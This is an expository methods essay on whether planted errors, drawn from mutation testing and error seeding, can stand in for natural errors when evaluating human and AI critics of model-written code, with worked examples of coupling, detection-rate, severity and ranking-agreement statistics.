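Two faults in code can look quite different and still break a program in the same way. Exact matching misses such pairs, so software testers compare faults by their effects. They run one set of tests on both faulty programs and count the faults as alike if both programs fail the same tests. Most of the evidence comes from real faults that human programmers made and later fixed, so it is more useful for judging the method than for learning about language models.

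### Small changes in place of real faults

The comparison comes from *mutation testing*, a way of judging test suites. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement. The altered program is a *mutant*, and a test *kills* it if the mutant's output on that test differs from the original's. The share of mutants that a suite kills is its mutation score. A suite that misses many mutants would probably miss many real faults too.

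That inference depends on two assumptions, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out in 1978. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so a small edit would fix most faults. The *coupling effect* is that tests that expose simple faults will very probably expose complex ones too.

The first assumption is doubtful for language models. A generator may make a one-character slip, such as writing `< end` for `<= end`, but it may also build the whole program around a wrong reading of the task. Missing requirements, which made up 40% of the invented team's natural errors, often can't be repaired with a small edit.

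Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. The invented team's 12 harmless edits were mutants of this kind. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, cite earlier estimates that 10% to 23% of mutants are equivalent to the original. They also argue against modelling mutants on past faults, because this favours test methods that find already known kinds of faults. Their argument supports planting changes everywhere when looking for unknown faults, but not when estimating a critic's detection rate.

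### Containment and intersection over union

Suppose the invented team tests the planted fault, the shortened loop `range(len(sales) - 1)`, and the real fault, `< end`, using lists of sales in date order. Four tests expose the planted fault, six expose the real one, and two expose both. In those two, the last sale in the list falls on the end day.

*Containment* is the share of tests exposing the planted fault that also expose the real one:

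containment = 2/4 = 0.50

*Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the same two tests by all the tests that expose at least one of the faults:

IoU = 2/(4 + 6 − 2) = 2/8 = 0.25

The measures can disagree because containment ignores tests that expose only the real fault. If only one test exposed the planted fault, and it was among the six that expose the real fault `< end`, containment would be 1 but IoU would be 1/6. Containment suits someone who writes tests to kill mutants and hopes these tests will catch real faults. IoU is better for judging whether a planted fault can stand in for a real one, because any test that exposes only one of the two faults lowers it.

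Both measures depend on the tests. If the last sale fell on the end day in every test, every test would expose both faults, and both measures would be 1. The suite has to include tests where the two faults could behave differently.

### Coupling in human-written code

Andrews and colleagues (2005) compared how well test suites detected mutants, real faults and faults planted by hand. According to the summary in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018), carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of a suite's ability to detect real faults, but hand-planted faults could make the suite look worse than it was. Human readers also had more trouble catching bugs planted by OpenAI's contractors than natural ones.

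In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added a test that exposed it. If the added test also killed mutants that the original suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. By this standard, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant.

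A test that runs new code will kill mutants (planted faults) in that code whatever the real fault looks like, so part of the similarity in how planted and real faults behave under test has nothing to do with resemblance. Tests that reached new code killed 28 additional mutants on average, compared with 2 for tests that didn't. Of the tests that reached no new code, 59% killed at least one additional mutant.

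Just and colleagues also read the 95 faults that weren't coupled to any mutant. Stronger versions of existing mutation rules could have produced mutants coupled to 25 of them, and new rules could have done so for 7. One programmer, for example, had called `indexOf`, which finds the first occurrence of a character, instead of `lastIndexOf`. They saw no obvious rule that would work for the other 63 faults.

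A real fault counts as coupled if the test that exposes it kills even one extra mutant, so the 73% doesn't show that most mutants resemble real faults. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) separates the share of real bugs that at least one mutant reproduces from the share of mutants that resemble a real bug. For an error injector, the first share corresponds to coverage and the second to how realistic its typical output is. The second share can be tiny. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) found that only 2% of the mutants that tests could kill led to tests that revealed real faults. A share that low matters much more to a team that scores a critic on its average over 400 planted errors than to someone who can generate thousands of mutants and needs only a few good ones.

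### Similar text and similar behaviour

Several tools try to plant faults that look like real ones. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) tested whether faults that look alike also behave alike. They used four tools to plant about 2.6 million faults in the corrected versions of Java programs, and compared them with 592 real faults. They measured textual similarity with BLEU, a score based on the short sequences of words or symbols that two texts share. They measured similarity in behaviour with the Ochiai coefficient, which divides the number of tests that expose both faults by the square root of the product of the numbers that expose each fault. For the shortened loop and `< end`, the coefficient would be 2/√(4 × 6), or 0.41.

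For 417 of the 592 real faults (70%), at least one planted fault caused exactly the same tests to fail as the real one. However, on average no more than about 12% of the planted faults did so.

Textual similarity hardly helped to find planted faults that behave like real ones. The planted faults whose text was closest to the real fault averaged an Ochiai coefficient of 0.42, the most distant ones 0.40, and randomly chosen ones 0.41. In one example, a programmer had left out a check for a missing value. A mutation that replaced the check's condition with `true` behaved identically to the real fault, although its BLEU score against that fault was only 0.48.

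The main comparison left little room for BLEU scores to vary with how alike the faults behaved, because every flawed program was a slightly edited copy of the same correct one. Average scores were around 0.95 even for the faults that behaved least alike. Ojdanic and colleagues found a similar pattern among only the faults in the same method as the real fault, which makes the result more convincing. BLEU is evidently a poor way to choose planted faults for judging test suites.

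Appearance matters more for critics than for tests, because critics read the code. A condition that is always true looks odd, so a critic may notice it without understanding the program, but a missing check leaves nothing odd to notice. A critic could detect these two faults at very different rates, even though they behave identically under test.

### Faults planted before and after training

An ordinary program usually gives the same result each time a test runs, but a critic may find an error in one attempt and miss it in the next. Neural networks pose a similar problem, because training the same network twice gives slightly different results. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) therefore measured the probability that each test exposes a fault.

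The researchers collected 86 real faults from four public datasets. The 19 from CleanML were faults in training data, such as missing values and duplicates. The others were faults in training programs, such as an unsuitable learning rate, with 25 from DeepFD, 18 from DeepLocalize and 24 from defect4ML. Each fault came with a corrected version, or they produced one by cleaning the data.

Two tools planted faults in the corrected versions. DeepCrime changed the training data or program, for instance by giving examples wrong labels, and then trained the network. DeepMutation++ changed an already trained network, for instance by adding noise to its weights or removing a layer. It ran both with its default settings and with a range of settings that affected up to all of the weights or neurons.

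The researchers trained each version five times and treated every item in the test data as a test. For a test item *x*, let *M*(*x*) be the share of the five runs in which the original network classified *x* correctly and the mutant got it wrong. Let *F*(*x*) be the same share for the network with the real fault. Then

coupling strength = Σₓ min(*M*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) / Σₓ *M*(*x*)

behavioural similarity = Σₓ min(*M*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) / Σₓ max(*M*(*x*), *F*(*x*))

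Coupling strength and behavioural similarity are containment and IoU with probabilities in place of yes-or-no results. Suppose three test items have *M* values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and *F* values of 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The smaller values from each pair add up to 0.6, the *M* values to 1.0 and the larger values from each pair to 2.4. Coupling strength is therefore 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60, and behavioural similarity is 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25.

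For each real fault, the researchers took the median score of the mutants made by each method:

| | Coupling strength | Behavioural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Highest median: planted before training | 56 faults (65%) | 64 faults (74%) |
| Highest median: planted after training, default settings | 9 faults (10%) | 1 fault (1%) |
| Highest median: planted after training, range of settings | 21 faults (24%) | 21 faults (24%) |
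| Effect size, before training against default settings | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Effect size, before training against range of settings | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The effect size is 0 if neither method has an advantage and 1 if planting before training gives the higher median every time. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The counts somewhat exaggerate the advantage because Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for planting before training. They did so because that method more often produced a few extremely realistic mutants.

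Even the better method produced mutants that only partly resembled real faults. Most kinds of change before training had a median coupling strength above 0.50, and the best reached about 0.60, but their median behavioural similarity was about 0.15 to 0.25. A single mutant with a coupling strength of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.20 would reproduce a quarter of the real fault's effect on the test data. Faults in training data were especially hard to imitate.

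Chance also lowers these scores. Suppose a mutant and a real fault behaved identically, and each had a 50% chance of showing up on any test item. With five independent runs of each, coupling strength would be about 0.75 and behavioural similarity about 0.6. A team could find the highest realistic score by training the version with the real fault another five times and comparing the two sets of runs.

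The study doesn't show that the timing alone made the difference, because DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ also use different changes and different filters. DeepCrime bases its changes on studies of real faults and discards mutants that are too easy to kill or can't be killed. The more realistic mutants also take longer to make. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which planting faults after training was about 60 to 150 times faster, because it avoids retraining the network for every mutant.

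A team might be able to do something similar with language models by removing a requirement from the task before the generator answers, instead of editing a finished answer. The omission would then affect the whole program. The results for neural networks are only a weak reason to expect this method to produce more realistic errors, but it would be easy to try.

### Faults in code written by models

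Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected faults by giving five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both normal task descriptions and versions with defects such as ambiguity or missing details. Of the 233,300 resulting programs, 73,785 were faulty. The researchers dropped every fault that at least a quarter of the tests exposed, then kept the remaining fault that was hardest to expose for each task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

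Hamidi and colleagues selected test suites that killed as many mutants (programs with planted faults) as the whole pool of available tests could. These suites triggered only 32% of the language models' faults, where triggering a fault means making the faulty program's output differ from the correct one's. Suites chosen to run every branch of the code did slightly better, at 39%. They conclude that planted faults, which often couple to human faults, don't couple to those of language models.

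That conclusion is too strong. The low rate comes from faults chosen because they were hard to expose, while Just and colleagues did not select faults for difficulty. The rate also doesn't show how much the tests that kill a particular mutant overlap with those that expose a particular fault. The invented team could measure this overlap by running the same tests on planted and natural errors in answers to the same task and calculating containment and IoU for each pair.

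### A panel of critics in place of tests

The team can apply the method to critics by replacing the tests with a fixed panel of critics and recording which of them find each error. This extends the studies above and still needs validation. Each critic should read every answer several times, because a critic's output varies between readings. The share of readings in which it finds the error replaces *M*(*x*) or *F*(*x*).

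Suppose four critics each make ten attempts on the two boundary errors (these rates are invented too):

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened loop (planted) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| `< end` (natural) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Smaller value | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Larger value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Coupling strength is 1.0/2.5 = 0.40, and behavioural similarity is 1.0/3.0 = 0.33. The first three critics mostly detect code that looks wrong by itself, while the fourth seems to compare the code with the task. A panel made up only of critics like the first three would have hidden this difference, so the panel should include models from different families, given different instructions. It should exclude any critic that the contractors used to select bugs.

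The critics also have to read a corrected version of each answer. A test counts as exposing a fault only if the correct program passes it. Similarly, a critic should get credit only if it reports the error in the flawed answer and doesn't make the same complaint about the corrected one. Otherwise, a critic that warns about boundaries in every loop would appear to find both errors.

Four critics provide far less information than hundreds of tests. If each critic either finds an error or misses it, only 16 patterns are possible, and unrelated errors will often share one. The team can pair natural errors with planted errors from other tasks to see how much similarity arises by chance. If four critics each read all 700 flawed answers ten times, they will produce 28,000 critiques, not counting critiques of the corrected versions, so the team may want to start with a subset.

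### Without executable tests

Testing a program requires knowing the correct result as well as running the code. Hamidi and colleagues had a reference solution for every task, so they could tell when an output was wrong. The checks in the tests, which a language model had written, caught only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The model tended to write checks that treated the faulty code's behavior as correct. When it wrote them from the task description without seeing the code, detection improved by around 6.6% on average. Without reference solutions, a team could therefore miss most faults, and two faults could look alike only because the checks caught neither.

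Prose can't be executed, but for a summary, a fixed list of questions can partly replace tests. A question exposes an error if the flawed summary leads to a different answer from the correct one. This works for a changed date or name, but not for a faulty argument whose conclusion happens to be right.

If the team has only a panel of critics, someone has to judge whether each critique describes the known error, and mistakes in those judgements can make planted and real errors seem more or less alike than they are. Critics are also influenced by wording, so a comment that gives away a planted bug could lead all of them to the error, though it would have no effect on a test.

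Another problem is that both formulas give zero divided by zero when the whole panel misses both the planted and the natural error in a pair. Leaving out such pairs would remove the errors for which better critics are most needed, so the team should report how many errors the whole panel missed in each sample.

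## Comparing how hard errors are to find and how much they matter

Planted and natural errors can be of the same types, yet people may find far more of one than the other, and the errors they miss may differ in how much damage they do. A team that wants its critic to catch serious errors that people overlook therefore has to compare both difficulty and severity, and it needs human reviewers for both comparisons.

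### Error seeding

In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed a way to estimate how many errors a program contains. It was the first method to depend on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. One person plants errors in the program, and colleagues who don't know where they are look for errors. They also find some *native* errors, which the programmers made themselves. If they find *v* of *S* planted errors and *n* native ones, the estimated number of native errors is

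*N* = *S* × *n* / *v*

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of native errors, with planted errors in place of the marked animals. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 24 native ones. The estimated total of native errors is 50 × 24 / 40 = 30, which leaves six to find. This assumes that reviewers find the same share of both kinds, 80%. If they find only 60% of the native errors, the true total is 24 / 0.60 = 40, and 16 are left.

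*Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to calculate confidence limits for the estimate, but these account only for chance. With ten times as many errors of both kinds, the limits would be narrower, but the estimate would still be a quarter too low.

The assumption matters even more when reviewers find every planted error. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives a formula for this case. If reviewers find all 50 planted errors and no native ones, the formula gives 50/51, or 98%, confidence that the program has no native errors. If the program had one native error that was as easy to find as the planted ones, it would be the last of the 51 to be found only once in 51 times. If native errors are harder to find, it would be last more often, and 98% is too high.

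Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, cite earlier work in which seeding gave good estimates of how many easy errors remained but poor estimates for difficult ones. They suggest this may be because people tend to plant faults that are simple to define and manage.

### Measuring difficulty

The hypothetical team recruits 20 reviewers who have seen neither the planted nor the natural errors. It randomly selects 100 answers with planted errors and 100 with natural errors, then adds 200 correct answers. Each reviewer gets 10 answers with planted errors, 10 with natural errors and 20 correct ones in random order, so two reviewers read each answer. No reviewer sees two answers to the same task, because a correct answer would reveal the error in a flawed one. Contractors have made harmless edits to half of the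 correct answers, so signs of editing don't reveal an error.

Reviewers get 20 minutes per answer. The limit has to be the same for both kinds of error, and it shouldn't be so short that reviewers find almost nothing or so long that they find almost everything. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, set a 10-minute limit and used shortened files so that people could finish in time.

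Reviewers mark the faulty passage and explain what is wrong. Someone who doesn't know where the error came from then decides whether the explanation describes the known error. Complaints about correct answers count as false alarms, because a reviewer could otherwise score well by objecting to everything.

Suppose the reviewers find the planted error in 124 of 200 readings (62%) and the natural one in 96 of 200 (48%). If the readings were independent, the 95% interval for the 14-point difference would run from about 4 to 24 points. But two people who read the same answer will tend to find or miss the same error. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, the interval widens to about 3 to 25 points.

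Each reviewer reads both kinds of error, so general differences in skill largely cancel out. If ten reviewers had read only planted errors and the other ten only natural ones, chance differences in skill between the two groups could have moved the result by 13 points in either direction, assuming individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 15 points.

Reviewers may also differ in how much easier they find planted errors than natural ones. A statistical model can allow for this. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the probability that reviewer *j* finds error *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be 1 for a planted error and 0 for a natural one. Then

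log [*d*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *d*ᵢⱼ)] = α + (β + *w*ⱼ) *p*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ

Here *u*ⱼ is the reviewer's general skill, *v*ᵢ is how easy the error is to find, and *w*ⱼ is how much the reviewer's advantage on planted errors differs from the average advantage, β. The team wants to estimate β and its interval. If reviewers differ in their advantage on planted errors, leaving out *w*ⱼ would make that interval too narrow.

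A small difference wouldn't prove a match. If the team had measured 2 points instead of 14, the interval would have run from about −9 to 13. For six of nine error types, *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of made-up citations, reports no significant difference between synthetic and real cases in title length, number of authors or year. The researchers don't claim that the two are equivalent, because too little data could produce the same result.

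To claim a match, the team should decide in advance how large a difference it can tolerate and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. For a limit of 5 points, it would need at least 970 readings of each kind, but its 300 natural answers, read twice each, provide only 600.

### How expectations change the search

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), human labellers missed targets less often as targets became more common, but raised more false alarms.

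Half of the answers in the invented team's experiment are flawed, but errors can be much rarer in practice. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real reviews of scientific papers and found 20 hallucinated claims, or about 1.7 per 100 reviews. The invented team's detection rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in everyday work. The difference in detection rates between planted and natural errors may be more reliable, but only if expecting errors helps reviewers equally with both.

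An experiment on visual search gives a reason to doubt this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among shapes like an L, with a T in 10% of the displays. Some students also got 50 extra displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each one. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Further tests suggested that the extra displays helped by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit.

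Something similar could happen in code review, although it is a very different task. More than half of the team's planted errors are logic errors, so reviewers might start looking mainly for those and overlook missing requirements, which are more common among the natural errors. This would make the planted errors seem easier to find than they are. Withholding feedback may not prevent it, because reviewers still notice which kinds of errors they keep finding. To check, the team can give a few extra reviewers only natural and correct answers, keep the share of flawed answers the same, and see whether they find more of the natural errors than the other reviewers do.

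What reviewers are told also affects how they search. In error seeding, testers normally don't know that errors have been planted (Cameron, 2013, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*). Reviewers who do know may look for signs of editing, or stop reading once they find one error that looks deliberate. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations affect a search differently depending on whether they come from instructions or experience, so neutral instructions don't make up for an unusual share of flawed answers.

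The invented team tells all reviewers that some answers contain errors, without saying how many or where they came from. To measure how much the wording matters, it could tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers that some errors are planted. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* used this kind of design for a related question, comparing reviews of the same code with and without a label attributing it to a language model.

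### Rating severity

Severity is the harm an error does if nobody catches it, so the people who rate it need to know what the error is. The team gives them the task, the answer and a short description of the error, but doesn't tell them whether the error was planted. Contractors and ordinary raters may describe bugs in different styles, so one person rewrites all the descriptions in the same format.

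Saunders and colleagues used four levels (minor, medium, major and critical), each meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. Describing the consequences at each level probably makes a scale easier to apply consistently. For code, the levels could be:

| Level | Consequence if nobody catches the error |
|---|---|
| 1. Minor | The results are right, but the code is slow or awkward to use |
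| 2. Medium | The results are wrong for unusual inputs |
| 3. Major | The results are wrong in ordinary use |
| 4. Critical | The code loses data, opens a security hole or does other damage that is hard to undo |

Descriptions of severity levels shouldn't mention how visible an error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) rates the severity of planted errors from "subtle" to "blatant", and most systems found more errors at the higher levels. This scale can't show whether severe errors are easier to find, because it already counts obvious errors as more severe.

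A scale can also favour one sample in less obvious ways. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, annotators gave a language model's imitations of student errors an average plausibility of 4.27 out of 5 and the students' real errors 3.78. According to the paper, errors scored higher when they looked like a single, clear misconception, and real errors were messier. Planted bugs may likewise seem more severe just because it is easier to say what is wrong with them.

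Averages are a poor way to compare such ratings, since the step from level 1 to level 2 needn't mean the same as the step from 3 to 4. Cliff's delta uses only the order of the levels. It compares every planted error with every natural one:

δ = (pairs where the planted error is more severe − pairs where the natural error is more severe) / all pairs

It runs from −1, if every natural error is more severe than every planted one, to 1 for the reverse. Suppose the raters place 100 errors of each kind as follows:

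| Level | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

The planted error is more severe in 4,800 of the 10,000 pairs, the natural one in 2,400, and the rest are ties. Delta is therefore (4,800 − 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.24, a moderate tendency for planted errors to be more severe. A bootstrap over tasks gives the interval. The team should also publish the counts, because delta can be zero even when the planted and natural errors have very different severities, such as when all planted errors are at level 2 and the natural ones are split evenly between levels 1 and 4.

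Language models aren't yet a safe substitute for human raters in judging how severe errors are. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted errors in image descriptions. People rated both gender and colour errors as highly severe, but most of the models scored gender errors low and colour errors disproportionately high. Newer models may do better, but a team would have to check them against human ratings before relying on them.

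### Severe errors that are hard to find

Two samples can match in difficulty and in severity and still differ in how many severe errors are hard to find. Suppose 100 planted and 100 natural errors are distributed like this (another invented example):

| | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and hard to find | 10 | 40 |
| Severe and easy to find | 40 | 10 |
| Minor and hard to find | 40 | 10 |
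| Minor and easy to find | 10 | 40 |

In each sample of 100 errors, half are severe and half are hard to find, and Cliff's delta for severity is zero. If reviewers find 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, they find 50 errors in each sample. But they miss 16 of the severe planted errors and 34 of the severe natural ones, so a team that relied on the planted set would underestimate the number of severe errors its reviewers miss by more than half.

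The simplest remedy is to compare detection rates separately at each level of severity. In this example, reviewers find 68% of the severe planted errors and 32% of the severe natural ones. Comparing rates is better than sorting individual errors into "hard" and "easy", which requires many readings of each answer. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding an error, two reviewers will both miss it a quarter of the time, and it will look harder to find than it is.

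There may be too few critical errors for a useful comparison. With 10 critical natural errors and two readings of each, the confidence interval for the detection rate extends more than 20 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The team should therefore have the errors rated for severity first, then include extra critical ones in the review.

### CriticGPT's inserted and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe than detected ones. They show this in two separate charts and give no numbers in the text, so readers can't tell how many bugs in each set were both severe and hard to find.

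They measured difficulty indirectly, by how often contractors rated human-written critiques comprehensive, which happened more often for detected bugs. A critique counted as comprehensive if it missed no "clear and severe" problem, so this measure mixes difficulty with severity. A critique that misses a minor bug can still be comprehensive. Inserted bugs would therefore have looked somewhat harder to find even if people had missed both kinds equally often. The contractors also rated whether critiques mentioned a known bug, and comparing those ratings for human critiques of the two sets would have been a more direct test.

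Still, inserted bugs probably were harder to find, because OpenAI selected the two sets in opposite ways. If a critic finds a bug with probability *d* in each attempt, the bug passes the contractors' check (at least one miss in three attempts) with probability

1 − *d*³

A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time passes in 27% of cases, and one that it finds 30% of the time passes in 97%. If contractors start with equal numbers of both and discard those that fail, only 22% of the remaining bugs are the easier kind.

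The natural set held only bugs that a person had already caught, so detection bias skewed it the other way, toward easy bugs. If people find 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones, as in the earlier example, the set of caught bugs is 80% easy. New reviewers with the same abilities would find 68% of the bugs in the caught set but only 33% in the set that passed the critic's check. These detection rates would differ by 35 percentage points even though both sets came from the same pool of bugs. The real effect was probably smaller, because OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule, and a bug that a critic misses may be easy for a person.

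Selecting for difficulty can also change the mix of error types. *FLAWS* (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant errors in scientific papers, then filtered out unsuitable errors in several steps. One step removed nearly all implementation errors, and the researchers note that the final mix no longer reflects the original one.

The selection doesn't obviously explain why the inserted bugs were more severe. If anything, the detected set should have skewed towards severe bugs, since every answer in it had received a low score. Perhaps contractors who had to plant a bug avoided minor ones.

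### What people and software find difficult

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often the same people find planted and natural errors in comparable model answers. Saunders and colleagues came fairly close in 2022. For each question, they used a summary by a model, an honest one by a person, and a misleading one by the same person. Six people who had not seen the text before each reviewed one summary, with no time limit and with or without help from a critic.

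Without help, readers found the intended flaw in 27% of the misleading summaries and criticised 54% of the model's summaries. The 54% isn't a detection rate, because any complaint counted and nobody had established which of the model's summaries were flawed. The people who wrote the misleading summaries were also told to include severe flaws that would take readers a long time to spot. The 27% therefore shows how well people can hide an error on purpose, and gives little idea of how hard the model's errors were to find.

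Aurigemma and Panko made an older comparison using errors made by people. They had 44 students each check one spreadsheet that other students had built. The students found 54 of 97 natural errors, or 56%, which is similar to the 50% to 80% that people usually found in earlier experiments with planted errors. Software did far worse on the natural errors than it had on planted ones. Two tools gave a useful warning in only 5 of 970 chances, whereas four tools in an earlier test had scored between 27% and 84% on planted errors.

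Aurigemma and Panko point out that 84% of the natural errors were planning errors, where the student had the wrong idea before typing anything. These errors may leave nothing unusual for a tool to detect. People found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the errors made while typing. The earlier experiments used different spreadsheets and mostly different tools, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But planted errors that are as hard for people to find as natural ones can evidently be much easier for software to find.

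Language models are far more capable than those tools, but they also have difficulties that people don't share. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking clinical notes are especially bad at noticing omissions. It cites a study by Biro and others in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Together, the AI systems tested found 93 of them, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A planted set with too few omissions could therefore be as hard as the natural errors for people but too easy for a critic model.

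Models can score much higher at finding planted errors than natural ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could locate errors in long descriptions of images, and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. F1 also depends on how much of the text is wrong, so these scores aren't detection rates. The researchers explain the gap by saying that a planted error is a small change to otherwise clean text, whereas a natural one is connected to how the model wrote the whole description.

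## Checking whether critic rankings carry over

A team that only wants to know which critic is best can score the same critics on planted and natural errors and check whether the two rankings match. *Ranking agreement* is the degree to which they do. It can be high even when the planted and natural errors differ in type, difficulty and severity, so it is an easier requirement to meet than matching detection rates. High agreement is also easy to overrate, because most published comparisons rank only a handful of systems, and agreement among so few may come from luck or from something unrelated to the errors.

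### Three sets of answers

The invented team decides which critics to compare before it sees any results, and it compares the ones it is choosing between. It leaves out any critic that its contractors used to select bugs. All critics review the same answers, with the same instructions and limit on the number of comments. Someone who doesn't know which critic wrote a critique decides whether it describes the known error.

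Each critic also reads the 200 correct answers from the human review. A critic that objects to every line will find many planted and natural errors, so detection rates alone could rank it first on both sets. If the critics have very different false alarm rates, the team can have each one attach a confidence to every comment, then drop the least confident comments until all critics object to the same share of correct answers.

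### Two critics that change places

The team tests two critics, A and B (not the ones in the first section's table), with these invented results:

| Critic | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Correct answers it objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 of 400 (70%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| B | 256 of 400 (64%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Critic A leads by 6 points on planted errors but trails by 10 on natural ones. The ranking reverses mainly because of the mix of error types, as the next section explains. A team that had only the planted errors would choose A and score 10 points lower at detecting the errors its generator makes.

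Chance could explain part of this. If the two critics' results are independent, the standard error of the planted gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.64 × 0.36/400) ≈ 0.033

The gap on planted errors is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold of 2. The gap on natural errors has a standard error of 0.040, so it is about 2.5 standard errors. B's lead on natural errors is therefore probably real, while A's lead on planted errors may be due to chance.

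The change in the gap between A and B is clearer than either gap alone. A does 16 points worse relative to B on natural errors than on planted ones, which is about 3.1 times the standard error of 5.2 points. Even if A and B were really tied on planted errors, the team could be fairly sure that planted errors make A look better relative to B than natural errors do.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because both critics read the same answers and will often find the same errors. Only the errors that one critic finds and the other misses affect the gap. If A alone finds *b* of *n* errors and B alone finds *c*, the standard error is

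√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose both critics find 232 of the planted errors, A alone finds 48 more, and B alone finds 24 more. The standard error is then 0.021, so the same 6-point lead is 2.9 standard errors. The team should record whether each critic found each error, since the totals don't show how many errors both critics found.

A bootstrap over tasks accounts for the overlap if it keeps every critic's result on each drawn error and ranks the critics again in each draw. If the results were independent, A would lead on the planted errors and B on the natural ones in about 96% of the draws.

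Suppose two critics each find a little over half of the natural errors, and their detection rates differ by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team would need about 1,550 natural errors if the critics' results were independent, or about 930 if the critics disagreed on only 30% of the errors. With 300, the team can rank only critics whose detection rates are fairly far apart.

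### Coefficients, chance and weak critics

With more than two critics, a coefficient can summarise how similar the two orders are. Kendall's τ counts pairs. If *C* pairs of critics are in the same order on both sets, *D* pairs are in opposite orders, and there are *n* critics,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Spearman's ρ uses the difference *d*ᵢ between each critic's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

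Both coefficients run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. These formulas assume no ties, but both coefficients have versions that allow for them. Kendall's is easier to interpret, since a τ of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs of critics keep their order. Spearman's gives more weight to a critic that moves many places.

Three critics can be ranked in six orders, so even if their ranking on planted errors were unrelated to their ranking on natural ones, the two would match exactly one time in six.

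| Critics | Chance of a perfect match | Chance that at most one pair is reversed | τ with one pair reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4% | 17% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.87 |

With three critics, even perfect agreement isn't significant at the 5% level.

Beating chance is also a low bar, because a team can raise the coefficient just by adding very weak critics. With only critics A and B, τ and ρ are both −1. If the team adds a critic that comes last on both sets, two of the three pairs agree, so τ rises to 0.33 and ρ to 0.5. With three weak critics that keep the same order among themselves, τ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9, yet the critic that ranks first on planted errors is still not the best on natural ones. The team should calculate agreement among the serious candidates only, and report how much detection of natural errors it would lose by choosing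 the critic that ranks first on planted errors, which here is 10 points.

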